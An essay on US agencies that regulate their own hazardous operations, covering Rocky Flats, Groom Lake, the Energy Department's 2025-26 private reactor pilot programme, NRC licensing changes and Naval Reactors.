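In 1972 Kentucky asked the Army, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Atomic Energy Commission to apply for state air pollution permits for their plants there. The agencies sent or offered the data that the application form required, but said they did not need permits. Kentucky argued that it used permits to collect data and hold plants to a timetable, and that the plants' duty to meet its emission limits meant little if it could not enforce it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the agencies. The Clean Air Act required federal plants to meet Kentucky's emission limits, but a plant without a permit would have to close even if it met every limit, so requiring permits would let a state official stop federal work. The Court would accept that only if Congress had made its intention "clear and unambiguous", and it found no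 such statement in the Act.

Congress passed RCRA a few months later, and it applied all waste requirements, "both substantive and procedural", to federal sites. The Energy Department eventually conceded that this included permits. But it claimed that its weapons plants were entirely exempt, because RCRA does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. A Department of Justice opinion gave examples of rules that might not apply for this reason, such as a rule that would force the department to publish secret nuclear data or prevent it from doing work that the Atomic Energy Act authorised.

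Environmental groups challenged the department over Y-12, a weapons components plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), a federal district court held that RCRA applied to the plant as far as it was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. It also found that the department had broken water pollution law by discharging pollutants without a permit.

The *Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2* (1992), by the jurors who later investigated Rocky Flats, shows that the department slowly narrowed the exemption it claimed for the plant. In 1983 it claimed that the whole plant was exempt. In 1984 it claimed an exemption only for mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. By 1986 it accepted that the law covered some mixed waste, but in 1987 it argued that residues containing plutonium were exempt. A federal judge, Lewis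 Babcock, rejected that argument in 1990. He also heard *Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (1991), a citizen suit under RCRA over waste at Rocky Flats.

### The search of Rocky Flats

According to the jurors, between January 1985 and June 1989 the department refused almost every request by the EPA or Colorado's health department to inspect Rocky Flats. It cited national security or said the agencies had no jurisdiction. When it applied in 1987 for a permit to burn waste in a new type of incinerator, it would not let the EPA inspect the incinerator to check Rockwell's statements in the application.

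The department was not doing the inspectors' job itself. Of its roughly 55 employees at the plant in late 1985, only two dealt with environmental and safety issues, both part-time. A new plant manager signed a long permit application in his first week without reading it. Rockwell often drafted the letters that the department sent on its own letterhead to regulators and reporters.

The FBI and the EPA investigated for two years and then obtained a search warrant. On 6 June 1989 about 75 agents entered the plant, and others searched the department's regional office in Albuquerque, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. An FBI agent, Jon Lipsky, had set out the grounds in a 116-page affidavit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerial Photos Spotted Peril at A-Plant, Affidavit Shows*, the agents were looking into several allegations:

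- Rockwell had secretly burned hazardous waste in Building 771, which the department had closed in October 1988 for safety reasons. The FBI had flown over the building with infrared cameras on three nights that December and concluded that the incinerator was running.
- Rockwell and department officials had falsely certified in 1985 that the plant's groundwater monitoring met the law.
- The plant had discharged pollutants into a creek and dumped waste without a permit.

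Lipsky also questioned an $8.6 million bonus that the department paid Rockwell in 1987 for excellent management. The department had rated the plant's waste handling highly, but other department findings described significant problems with radioactive contamination and incomplete reports from the company.

These were allegations in support of a warrant, and the danger to the public was uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reported that Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, said tests showed "absolutely clean, drinkable water". The grand jurors did not try to determine whether the violations had harmed anyone's health.

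The department suspended nuclear operations after the search and replaced Rockwell with the contractor EG&G in January 1990. The plant never made weapons components again. In *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"*, a history published by the department, Buffer (2003) notes that the sudden shutdown left large quantities of plutonium and other hazardous material inside the plant. Stopping a dangerous plant can therefore create new hazards, and an inspector with access in 1985 could have asked for a more orderly closure.

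### Who escaped prosecution

A special grand jury of 23 citizens began work in August 1989 and sat for two and a half years. In January 1992 its members reported that they had approved indictments against companies and against current and former employees of the contractors and the government. They also recommended that the plant close.

A federal indictment needs the signature of a government lawyer, and the US attorney for Colorado did not sign. Prosecutors instead settled with Rockwell, which pleaded guilty in March 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Oswald's *FBI agent who raided Rocky Flats Plant to speak* lists four felonies and six misdemeanours. No individual went on trial. In January 1993 the judge released only a redacted version of the grand jury's report, although a full text later circulated unofficially.

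The jurors' report does not prove that a trial would have ended in convictions, though they believed that officials had escaped justice. They used the preponderance of the evidence as their standard, so they had to think each finding only more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the court would also have heard the defence. Employees could have argued that they did what the department wanted. By the jurors' account, the department left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's largest bonuses, so the company could earn millions most easily by concentrating on production.

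A grand jury cannot indict a federal agency, so the jurors named the Energy Department as an "unindicted co-conspirator". A prosecutor also told them that they could not charge anyone under the Clean Water Act for releasing radioactive material into rivers or reservoirs, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that the Act did not cover such material. Working for the government did not protect Rockwell from prosecution for its handling of chemical waste, and individual department officials could also have been prosecuted.

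### Fines for past violations

Less than a month after Rockwell's plea, the Supreme Court decided whether a state could fine the department itself. Ohio had sued in 1986 over pollution from a uranium processing plant at Fernald. The two sides settled nearly everything else and agreed on how much the department would pay if the law allowed a fine.

In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished coercive fines, which pressure an agency to obey a court order and typically grow until the agency complies, from punitive fines, which penalise past violations. The department accepted that it could face coercive fines under both RCRA and the Clean Water Act, but claimed sovereign immunity from punitive fines.

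The justices agreed, because Congress must waive this immunity unequivocally and courts read any waiver narrowly. RCRA's section on federal sites referred to permits, reports, injunctions and sanctions for disobeying an injunction, all of which concern future conduct, and did not mention penalties for past violations. Both laws also allowed citizens to sue the United States, and Ohio argued that this exposed the government to the ordinary civil penalties. But those penalties applied to a "person", and the general definition of that word left out the United States.

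Ohio warned that agencies would not comply without the threat of punishment. Justice David Souter replied for the majority that coercive fines could cost an agency just as much, so it would be unwise to plan on ignoring the law. But those fines can start only after someone has discovered a violation and obtained a court order. At Rocky Flats the department had kept inspectors out for more than four years, and under this ruling it would have owed nothing for that period.

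Congress responded in October 1992 with the Federal Facility Compliance Act. The Act amended RCRA's section on federal sites to make agencies liable for punitive as well as coercive fines. It also allowed the EPA to issue administrative orders against other federal agencies, as it does against companies, though the agency receiving an order may first discuss it with the EPA's head. Federal employees do not personally pay civil fines for official acts, but they can face criminal charges. Because the country had little capacity to treat mixed waste, Congress set a three-year delay on fines for storing it and told the Energy Department to draw up treatment plans.

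This removed one of the main obstacles to enforcement at Rocky Flats. The jurors had written that some department employees ignored the EPA because they knew one federal agency could not penalise another. The department had also refused to sign any agreement with the EPA that set fines for breaches. But the Act changed only the waste law, so *Ohio* still protects agencies from punitive fines under the Clean Water Act. The Act also left in place the President's power to exempt a site.

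### The workers at Groom Lake

Two sheet metal workers, Robert Frost and Walter Kasza, died after working at the base near Groom Lake. Frost had a liver disease associated with smoke from chemicals, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and Kasza had cancer. Their widows and several anonymous former workers said the Air Force had burned hazardous waste in the open, and in 1994 they filed two suits under RCRA. Helen Frost's suit accused the Air Force of breaking the rules on storing, treating and disposing of waste. Stella Kasza's suit accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base, obtain its inventory and publish the results.

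The EPA began an inspection in December 1994, after Kasza sued, and finished it in March 1995. The Air Force submitted its inventory, and the two agencies signed an agreement on future compliance.

The Air Force withheld nearly all the evidence Frost requested. It relied on the state secrets privilege, a rule made by judges that lets the government keep military secrets out of a court case. Under the procedure the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, the government can withhold the evidence however badly the other side needs it.

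Sheila Widnall, the Secretary of the Air Force, gave the government's reasons in a public declaration, and officials gave more detail in classified ones. She explained that foreign intelligence services collect samples of air, water and soil because the chemicals in them can identify military operations and capabilities. Publishing what is in a base's waste is as useful to them as publishing a list of the chemicals the base uses. Analysis can reveal what a material is made of and where it is vulnerable. Even the absence of a chemical helps, because it lets an adversary rule out some kinds of work. Disclosure could therefore put the lives of American personnel at risk.

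This argument is stronger than it may first appear. If the base was testing an aircraft with a coating that hides it from radar, a rival might learn about the coating from a description of the ash. Redacting the documents might not help, since details that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined, which officials call the mosaic theory. Even a public ruling on whether there was hazardous waste at the base would give something away, and a disclosure can't be undone. Widnall also pointed out that Nevada inspectors with security clearances had had access since 1990, so the Air Force could argue that it was keeping the findings from the public without escaping inspection.

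### The President's exemption

In *Doe v. Browner* (1995), the federal district court in Nevada held that the EPA had to publish its inspection report and the inventory. RCRA made no exception for classified information, but it allowed the President to exempt a federal site from any of its requirements in the "paramount interest of the United States". The judge gave the EPA time to ask for an exemption.

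President Bill Clinton granted the Groom Lake base an exemption on 29 September 1995. It excused the base from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, but left the other waste rules in force. President Jimmy Carter had granted a much broader exemption in 1980, which freed Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico, from RCRA and other environmental laws altogether.

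The President can grant or renew an exemption under RCRA for at most a year at a time, and must report each one to Congress the following January with the reasons. A lack of money can justify an exemption only if the President has asked Congress for the money and Congress has refused. Clinton renewed the Groom Lake exemption in 1996 and 1997, and President George W. Bush renewed it in 2002 in the White House's *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada*. According to the grand jurors, the Energy Department never requested an exemption for Rocky Flats. It refused access instead, and so avoided the yearly decision and the report to Congress.

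### What survived in court

The Ninth Circuit ruled on both suits in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The judges read the classified declarations in private and accepted the Air Force's claim. They dismissed Frost's suit because its subject was itself a state secret. They held that Kasza's claims were moot because the EPA had done the inspection and the President had lifted the duty to publish. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

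| Part of the waste law | Position at Groom Lake after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Rules on storing, burning and dumping waste | In force, but only officials with clearances can check them |
| EPA inspections and the Air Force's inventory | In force, under the agreement between the two agencies |
| Inspections for earlier years | The court refused to order them |
| Public access to the reports | Suspended for classified information while an exemption is in force |
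| Suit against the Air Force over its waste | Blocked by the state secrets privilege |
| Suit against the EPA for failing to inspect | Possible, but moot once the EPA complied |

The district judge found that Kasza's suit had led to the inspection and inventory, which entitled her to some of her legal costs. In *Kasza v. Whitman*, the Ninth Circuit later upheld a refusal to pay Frost's legal costs. But the 1994 inspection could not show what the men had breathed years earlier, and their families could not read the report.

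Judge A. Wallace Tashima agreed with the outcome but disagreed with the majority that the privilege and the exemption could both cover information that RCRA makes public. The majority reasoned that the privilege keeps evidence out of a lawsuit, while the exemption lifts a regulatory duty. Tashima answered that both protect state secrets, and that Congress had given the decision to the President alone. If a department head can withhold the same information in court, nobody has to renew the decision each year or report it to Congress. His objection seems right as a matter of oversight, though it would not have helped the widows, because an exemption was already in place.

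The government also controlled criminal enforcement. Justice Department lawyers investigated possible environmental crimes at the base, then closed the case. Other lawyers from the same department defended both the Air Force and the agency that was supposed to regulate it, the EPA. The plaintiffs called this a conflict of interest, but the court found no grounds to remove the lawyers.

### When a state may regulate a federal contractor

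A state that cannot regulate the Energy Department may try to regulate its contractors. Washington state did this at Hanford, a former plutonium production site where contractors employ most of the cleanup workers. A 2018 state law made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford to claim compensation for illness. The law did not cover state or private employees at the site, and it raised the federal government's costs.

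The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Washington's law in *United States v. Washington* (2022). A state may not regulate the federal government directly, or single out the government or its contractors for worse treatment, unless Congress clearly consents. Washington relied on a 1936 statute that lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land (Duff 2022, *At a Vestige of the Manhattan Project, a Fight over Workers' Compensation*). The justices held that the statute did not clearly authorize Washington's law, because it could reasonably be read to cover only laws that apply to employers generally. They quoted the requirement of a clear mandate from *Hancock*.

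A state can therefore apply its general compensation law to a federal contractor, but it cannot write a stricter one for federal contractors alone. The rule protects the federal government from state legislatures that want to benefit their own residents at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere. It is harder to defend when a danger exists mainly at a federal site, since a law aimed at that danger may look like discrimination. A state may be able to avoid this problem by writing a broader law. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Washington replaced the 2018 law with one that no longer applied only to people working for the United States.

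## Private reactors moved under Energy Department approval

For decades, the section 110 exemption mattered mainly at government-owned plants. In 2025 the Trump administration applied it to companies that hope to sell small reactors to data centres, factories and military bases. These companies pay for their own test reactors and would normally need an NRC licence to run them. Those that join the Energy Department's Reactor Pilot Program need approval only from the department, which Congress left in charge of its own nuclear safety in 1974.

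### A contract instead of a licence

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy in May 2025. One of them, Executive Order 14301, the White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), required the energy secretary to set up a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories. The secretary had to approve at least three reactors, with the goal that all three would reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary.

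The order relies on the words "under contract with and for the account of" in section 110. One obstacle was the NRC's power to license government demonstration reactors meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. Trump dealt with this by formally finding that the first advanced reactors would only test whether the technology works, because almost nobody had yet deployed one in America. They would count as research as long as the department had "sufficient control" over them and they produced no commercial electricity.

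This reading is debatable. The Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) describes the test reactors as prototypes that can "inform full-scale commercial deployment". The companies also pay for them. A senior official, Michael Goff, told executives in June 2025 that the programme was "not a funding opportunity", according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). A company that pays for its reactor and hopes to sell copies is not clearly building it for the government's account. The order also does not define "sufficient control".

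The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, can use its own exclusion for reactors with "military purposes". Those purposes may include selling limited amounts of electricity off base, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026). Another of the May orders, the White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, gave the Army until 30 September 2028 to start running a reactor at a domestic base, with the Army as the regulator. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies under its Janus programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

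Neither route lets a company sell reactors to ordinary civilian customers. For that it still needs the NRC.

### Who approves a pilot reactor

The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an article that strongly favours the programme, lists five stages of approval:

1. The company signs a partnership agreement with the department.
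2. The two sides make a nuclear safety design agreement.
3. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis for approval.
4. It submits a final safety analysis.
5. The department reviews whether the reactor and its operators are ready to start.

About 30 experts from across the department did the reviews, with around a dozen on loan from the NRC. E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* reports that NRC guidance signed in December lets the commission's staff observe, ask questions and submit input, but they cannot refuse an approval. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the final permission for Aalo Atomics, one of the pilot companies, to load fuel.

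Each company also has a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The team's members come from the secretary's office, the department's lawyers and its nuclear energy office, and each reports directly to the secretary. The department told NPR that the team has no authority over the safety reviewers. But the reviewers also work for the secretary, and the President had given the secretary a deadline.

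| Power | Under an NRC licence | Under department approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or stop | The NRC | The energy secretary and the secretary's officials |
| Inspect | NRC inspectors | Department staff, with help from NRC staff on loan |
| Publish | The NRC normally publishes applications and its reviews, without secret or proprietary details | The department decides, within disclosure law |
| Punish | The NRC can fine the company or revoke its licence | The department can withdraw approval, and can fine contractors that the 1988 law covers |

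Neighbours can still contest a reactor licence at the NRC, although it has recently put its licensing hearings on tighter schedules, usually 18 months for a new commercial reactor (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The Energy Department's process gives them no equivalent way to object. The safety board that advises on the weapons plants has no role over these private reactors, because its statute covers only defence facilities.

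The public also has less say over the department's rules. Some are federal regulations, which the department can change only after it publishes a proposal and takes comments. But many of the detailed requirements are in "orders", internal directives that bind a company through its agreement with the department. Officials can rewrite these without consulting anyone outside the department.

In January 2026 the department proposed to drop some worker safety standards for the reactor programme, including those on respiratory protection and welding. The standards were in the Code of Federal Regulations, so the department had to publish its proposal. By then it had rewritten more than a dozen orders without the public's knowledge.

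### The rewritten orders

NPR obtained the new orders, which the department had given to the companies but not published, and reported on them that same month. NPR counted more than 750 pages cut, which left about a third of the original text. The department later said it had cut more than 900 of over 1,500 pages of guidance and reduced the steps before construction from 17 to 11.

| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders | Department's reply |
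|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages in total | One order of 23 pages | It removed nothing "significant to security", only unnecessary and costly requirements |
| Radiation doses | Operators keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), even below the legal limit | No ALARA requirement | "the ALARA standards have not changed" |
| Critical safety systems | One engineer takes responsibility for understanding each system | No such requirement | The role was an "unnecessary burden", and other processes ensure safety |
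| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order that keeps some lines from the manual | All necessary requirements remain, in a more "user friendly" format |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "should be avoided" | The department follows EPA requirements and still protects people and the environment from "undue risks" |

The orders also removed a requirement to use the "best available technology" to protect water supplies, and raised the radiation dose a worker can receive before it triggers an official accident investigation.

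Page counts are a poor measure of safety. The department argues that it now sets the safety standard and lets the company decide how to meet it, without prescribing details such as fitness tests for guards. Many regulators work this way, and the approach suits new designs that the old rules did not foresee. But reviewers have fewer specific requirements to check, so their judgement matters more. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump dismissed him in 2025, told NPR that companies may also find it harder to know what they must do to comply.

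Some of the changes are plainly substantive. One replaces a prohibition on discharging waste into sewers with a statement that such discharges "should be avoided", which a company doesn't clearly violate by discharging waste. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, warned that companies relying on the looser wording could violate the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

The security cuts removed detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and limits on guards' working hours. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the industry's safety, was especially worried about the cuts because some of the new designs use more highly enriched uranium, which thieves might want.

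Experts disagree about ALARA. Campbell said that without it companies could use less concrete shielding and let staff work longer shifts, which would save money but could increase doses. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, thought the principle was worth reconsidering because managers had often applied it too strictly. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, accepted that it cost the industry money but did not think it had been a major problem. The department told NPR that the standards had not changed, but Wright had approved the end of ALARA in a memo that month, and staff had begun removing it from the orders the previous August.

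The department said the copies it gave companies were part of an "iterative effort" to develop the rules. The copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and were not marked as drafts. In February 2026 the department told NPR, which had filed a freedom of information request, that the orders were now on its Idaho office's website. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that two companies had by then completed their preliminary safety analyses. The department had begun approving designs under the rules before outsiders could read them. Huff, who was open to changing ALARA, objected to the secrecy and said she would have wanted public discussion of the looser environmental rules.

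### Four reactors in a month

Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first of the four test reactors to reach criticality, on 4 June 2026 at Idaho National Laboratory, the department's main reactor site. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed on 18 June at a state energy laboratory in Utah. Two more reached criticality in Idaho: Deployable Energy's Unity on 30 June and Aalo's test reactor at about 12.20 a.m. on 4 July. The trade magazine POWER (2026) gives these dates and sites.

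In the Department of Energy (2026) announcement, Wright said Trump had asked for three reactors and "we have surpassed that ask and delivered four". One of the four, Unity, belonged to a successor scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, so the pilot itself produced three. The order had called for reactors outside the national laboratories, but only Ward 250 was outside them. Construction was still very fast. Huff had told NPR that research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction, and Aalo said it had needed eight months from breaking ground.

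### What zero-power criticality can prove

In a chain reaction, *k* is the ratio of fissions in one generation of neutrons to fissions in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out unless an outside source supplies neutrons. At exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate. Aalo's operators approached a *k* of 1 by adding fuel a little at a time and comparing the neutron readings with their model's predictions.

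In a zero-power test, the reaction runs so slowly that the reactor produces almost no heat. Engineers can still find out how strongly each control rod slows the reaction, how far below criticality the rods can hold the core, and whether their computer model predicts the flow of neutrons correctly. These measurements matter for safety because an error in them could be dangerous at any power.

The test cannot show whether the reactor can cool itself. After a long run at full power, the fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay even when the chain reaction has stopped, and failure to remove this heat led to the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A core that has run at almost no power has little decay heat and contains few of the radioactive products that could escape in an accident. Its materials also have not been exposed to months of heat and radiation.

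Aalo has yet to combine nuclear fuel with liquid sodium, the coolant in its commercial design. It is first building a separate rig without fuel to circulate 60,000 pounds of sodium. It will then combine fuel and coolant in a plant that produces 30 megawatts of heat, and it expects to demonstrate that plant's operation and safety systems in 2028.

Four successful start-ups are also weak evidence about the department's new rules. Even if each start-up carried a one in ten chance of a serious accident, far more than any regulator would accept, all four would go well about 66 per cent of the time. Longer runs at full power should provide better evidence. In late October 2026 the department approved the final safety analysis for Radiant's Kaleidos, a one-megawatt reactor in Idaho. Freedom Bunker calls this the industry's first such approval to cover full-power operation.

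### Is it better to build first?

The best argument for the programme is that a company learns things from a real reactor that it cannot learn on paper. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* notes that American nuclear developers have often gone straight from early designs to a full-scale commercial plant, so the first customer pays for every mistake. When a utility added two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, builders repeatedly had to stop to solve a problem, and sometimes had to ask the regulator for approval before continuing. With a small prototype, developers can discover cheaply that a part doesn't fit or that operators cannot follow a procedure.

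This is a good argument for test reactors, but a weaker one for removing the outside regulator, because the NRC also licenses research and test reactors. The department offers a faster review. The NRC took almost 42 months to review the design of one small reactor, by NuScale, and a young company may run out of money waiting that long. For a zero-power test on remote government land, where little radioactive material could escape, a lighter and faster review seems reasonable.

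The argument weakens as the reactors become more powerful and move closer to towns. Last Energy plans to start a pilot reactor on a Texas A&M University campus with the same full-scale core as its 20-megawatt commercial design. Breakthrough Journal, which defends the programme, concedes that the administration chose the order's 4 July date for effect. The department could have published the rules before using them, or asked an outside group to comment on each safety analysis, without slowing down.

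### Reusing the approvals

Executive Order 14300 partly determines how thoroughly the NRC will review a pilot company's commercial reactor. Section 5(d) calls for a faster path to approval for designs that the Energy Department or the military has tested and that "have demonstrated the ability to function safely". The NRC is to focus on new risks and not revisit those that these departments have already addressed.

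NRC regulations require a company with a novel reactor design to demonstrate that its safety features work, normally through analysis, tests, operating experience or a prototype. On 2 April, the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would let the company cite an earlier approval by the Energy Department or the military instead. The company would have to explain how that approval satisfies NRC requirements and account for any changes in the design, the site or the safety assumptions.

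The NRC received 136 separate comments on the rule. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, supporters including Valar Atomics and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called ordinary licensing slow and expensive. The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies from Oregon and New York. Opponents feared that the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the military's evidence may be classified.

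On 22 October the NRC released the final rule, which keeps the new option. In response to the comments, the NRC added that applicants must still meet all NRC and statutory requirements. Freedom Bunker reports that the rule takes effect on 25 November 2026. Guidance for using the new path took effect two days earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), and a proposed set of microreactor rules includes a similar provision.

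Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had promised there would be no "rubber stamping". The final rule likewise does not allow the NRC "to forego an independent review". But in its April proposal the NRC expected to save money by not repeating the Energy and Defense departments' technical reviews where they overlapped with its own. It can save this money and still review independently only if its staff check the departments' work closely enough to find a mistake.

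Much depends on whether the NRC reuses only the department's test data or also its approvals. Test data are valuable whoever approved the test, and an independent reviewer can examine how the company made the measurements. An approval is a judgement that the evidence met the department's rules, which the department had just shortened while working to a presidential deadline. If the NRC relies on that judgement as well as the data, a weakness in the first review can carry over into a commercial licence. Senators asked Nieh in May how the NRC would assess the validity of the other departments' data. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that he did not answer directly.

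NRC staff on loan to the department may help, since they will have seen how it reached its decisions. But if they later handle the commercial application, they may have to criticise work they contributed to.

### A smaller commission

The NRC is taking on this task with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) covers the NRC's workforce, and Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) reports its main figures. Staff numbers fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, as about 740 people left and 270 joined. In fiscal 2025 the NRC lost 12.4 per cent of its workforce, up from 7.6 per cent the year before. Nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned, and the NRC dismissed only four.

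One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators in May that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks". Their loss may matter more than the total, because finding flaws in another agency's analysis takes experience. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts in fiscal 2027.

According to Freedom Bunker, most of the officials and outside parties GAO spoke to were not concerned about the NRC's ability to ensure safety or finish reviews on time, and by spring 2026 new hires again outnumbered departures. The smaller agency also showed it can work quickly by approving construction of a small reactor, the BWRX-300, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. GAO thought it was too soon to assess whether new working methods had made up for the lost staff.

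The NRC is also reducing the role of its own outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule of 17 November that limits the committee to reviews the NRC considers legally necessary and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would lose its power to recommend new rules and its right to an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee must still review applications for new commercial reactors, so it should review a pilot company's design at that stage.

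## The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a licence from the NRC or its predecessor, and it reports that none has had an accident. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) counts 69 nuclear submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and three moored training ships at the end of 2025. Naval Reactors, the office in charge of their power plants, writes and enforces its own safety rules. It is partly under the Energy Department, whose weapons plants also regulated themselves, with much worse results.

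### One director, two departments

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain and later an admiral, started the programme in 1948. By 1949 the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission had agreed that he would run reactor development for both, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's official handbook (2025). He stayed for more than 33 years.

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, as Rickover retired, to keep the arrangement going without him. The order requires one person with a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion to head the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department (Reagan Library, 1982). The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years unless the secretaries of both departments agree to end it early. A director can therefore outlast most of the officials who might want a ship finished sooner.

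Congress later gave the order the force of law. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* keeps it in effect "until changed by law", so a president cannot revoke it alone. Congress repeated this in December 2025 in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The current director, Admiral William Houston, was nominated for the full eight years, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*.

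The director is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, and for choosing and training the people who run it. An official who saves money with a poor design will probably still be there when the reactor needs repairs. A summary of the order by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private group of former staff, lists "independent authority to prescribe and enforce its own safety standards".

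The NRC does not license naval reactors, and the weapons plants' safety board has no jurisdiction over them, so no outside body can refuse permission for one on safety grounds. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can review naval designs when the Energy Department asks, but it can only advise. The EPA and the states inspect the programme's laboratories and land-based training reactors under air, water and waste laws.

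### How the programme checks itself

Engineers at headquarters in Washington make all the major technical decisions and write the standards for laboratories, shipyards and suppliers. Workers must follow written procedures word for word. Any departure from them counts as a "deficiency", and so does anything involving radiation that someone could have done better. Technicians who monitor radiation must stop anyone whose work could lead to a deficiency.

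Each shipyard has a resident representative who reports directly to the director and has at least one assistant who audits radiation controls full-time. The shipyard also has its own auditors, and headquarters sends further inspectors. Because headquarters does not rely on the shipyards to report their own problems, a shipyard manager who is behind schedule cannot stop bad news from reaching Washington.

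Selection is also unusually centralised. The director told senators in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did. Recruits spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning to operate a reactor, on a moored ship or at a land-based plant. They must qualify on a working reactor before they join a ship, and again on board. Officers later take an examination set by headquarters, and must complete a course there before they can command a nuclear ship. Rickover wanted operators to understand why a procedure worked so that they could cope with the unexpected.

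The programme also expects its engineers to argue against proposed decisions. Staff with a minority view should put it to senior managers, and if nobody disagrees, the managers must look for weaknesses themselves. This is meant to prevent a common failure in large projects, where each engineer assumes that someone else would have objected.

### A record the programme compiles

According to the latest official figure, the Navy's reactors had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) by December 2024. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reported that there had "never been a reactor accident". The ships had travelled 177 million miles, a figure that the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) updated to more than 179 million. The programme compiles these figures itself, and its director approves the annual reports on radiation.

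This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about rare accidents than it may seem. If every reactor carried the same annual risk *p*, the chance of no accident in 7,600 reactor-years would be about *e*^(−7,600*p*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 2,500, so the record rules out only risks higher than that with 95 per cent confidence. The NRC's goal for commercial reactors is less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. With its present number of reactors, the Navy would need about 230 more years without an accident to show from its record alone that it meets this goal.

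The radiation figures are better evidence of good management, because the programme measures doses every year. In 1967 it adopted an annual limit of 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) per person, 27 years before this became the federal limit. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The workforce's total dose in 2025 was about 2 per cent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy had more nuclear ships than in 1966.

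Mueller and colleagues explain that the programme has repeatedly widened its definition of a radiological "incident" to cover smaller mistakes, so the number of incidents cannot show whether safety has improved. The wider definition is useful because staff learn from small errors before they become large ones, but it leaves outsiders without a consistent count of near misses. The programme prefers a separate Energy Department measure, which calls for an accident board when someone receives at least 10 rem, a threshold that no event has met.

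The programme also decides which injury claims belong in its main table. Up to 2023 it counted 1,902 claims, of which 73 had succeeded, nearly all of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified on the basis of radiation exposure. In 2023 it stopped adding new veterans' claims to the table, arguing that the awards had no scientific basis. It reports in a footnote that veterans filed 1,640 claims in 2025 alone and won 128. Most of these claimants had received less than 1 rem over their careers, so the Navy may well be right that radiation was not the cause. Even so, the programme stopped including an outside body's decisions in its main table because it disagreed with them.

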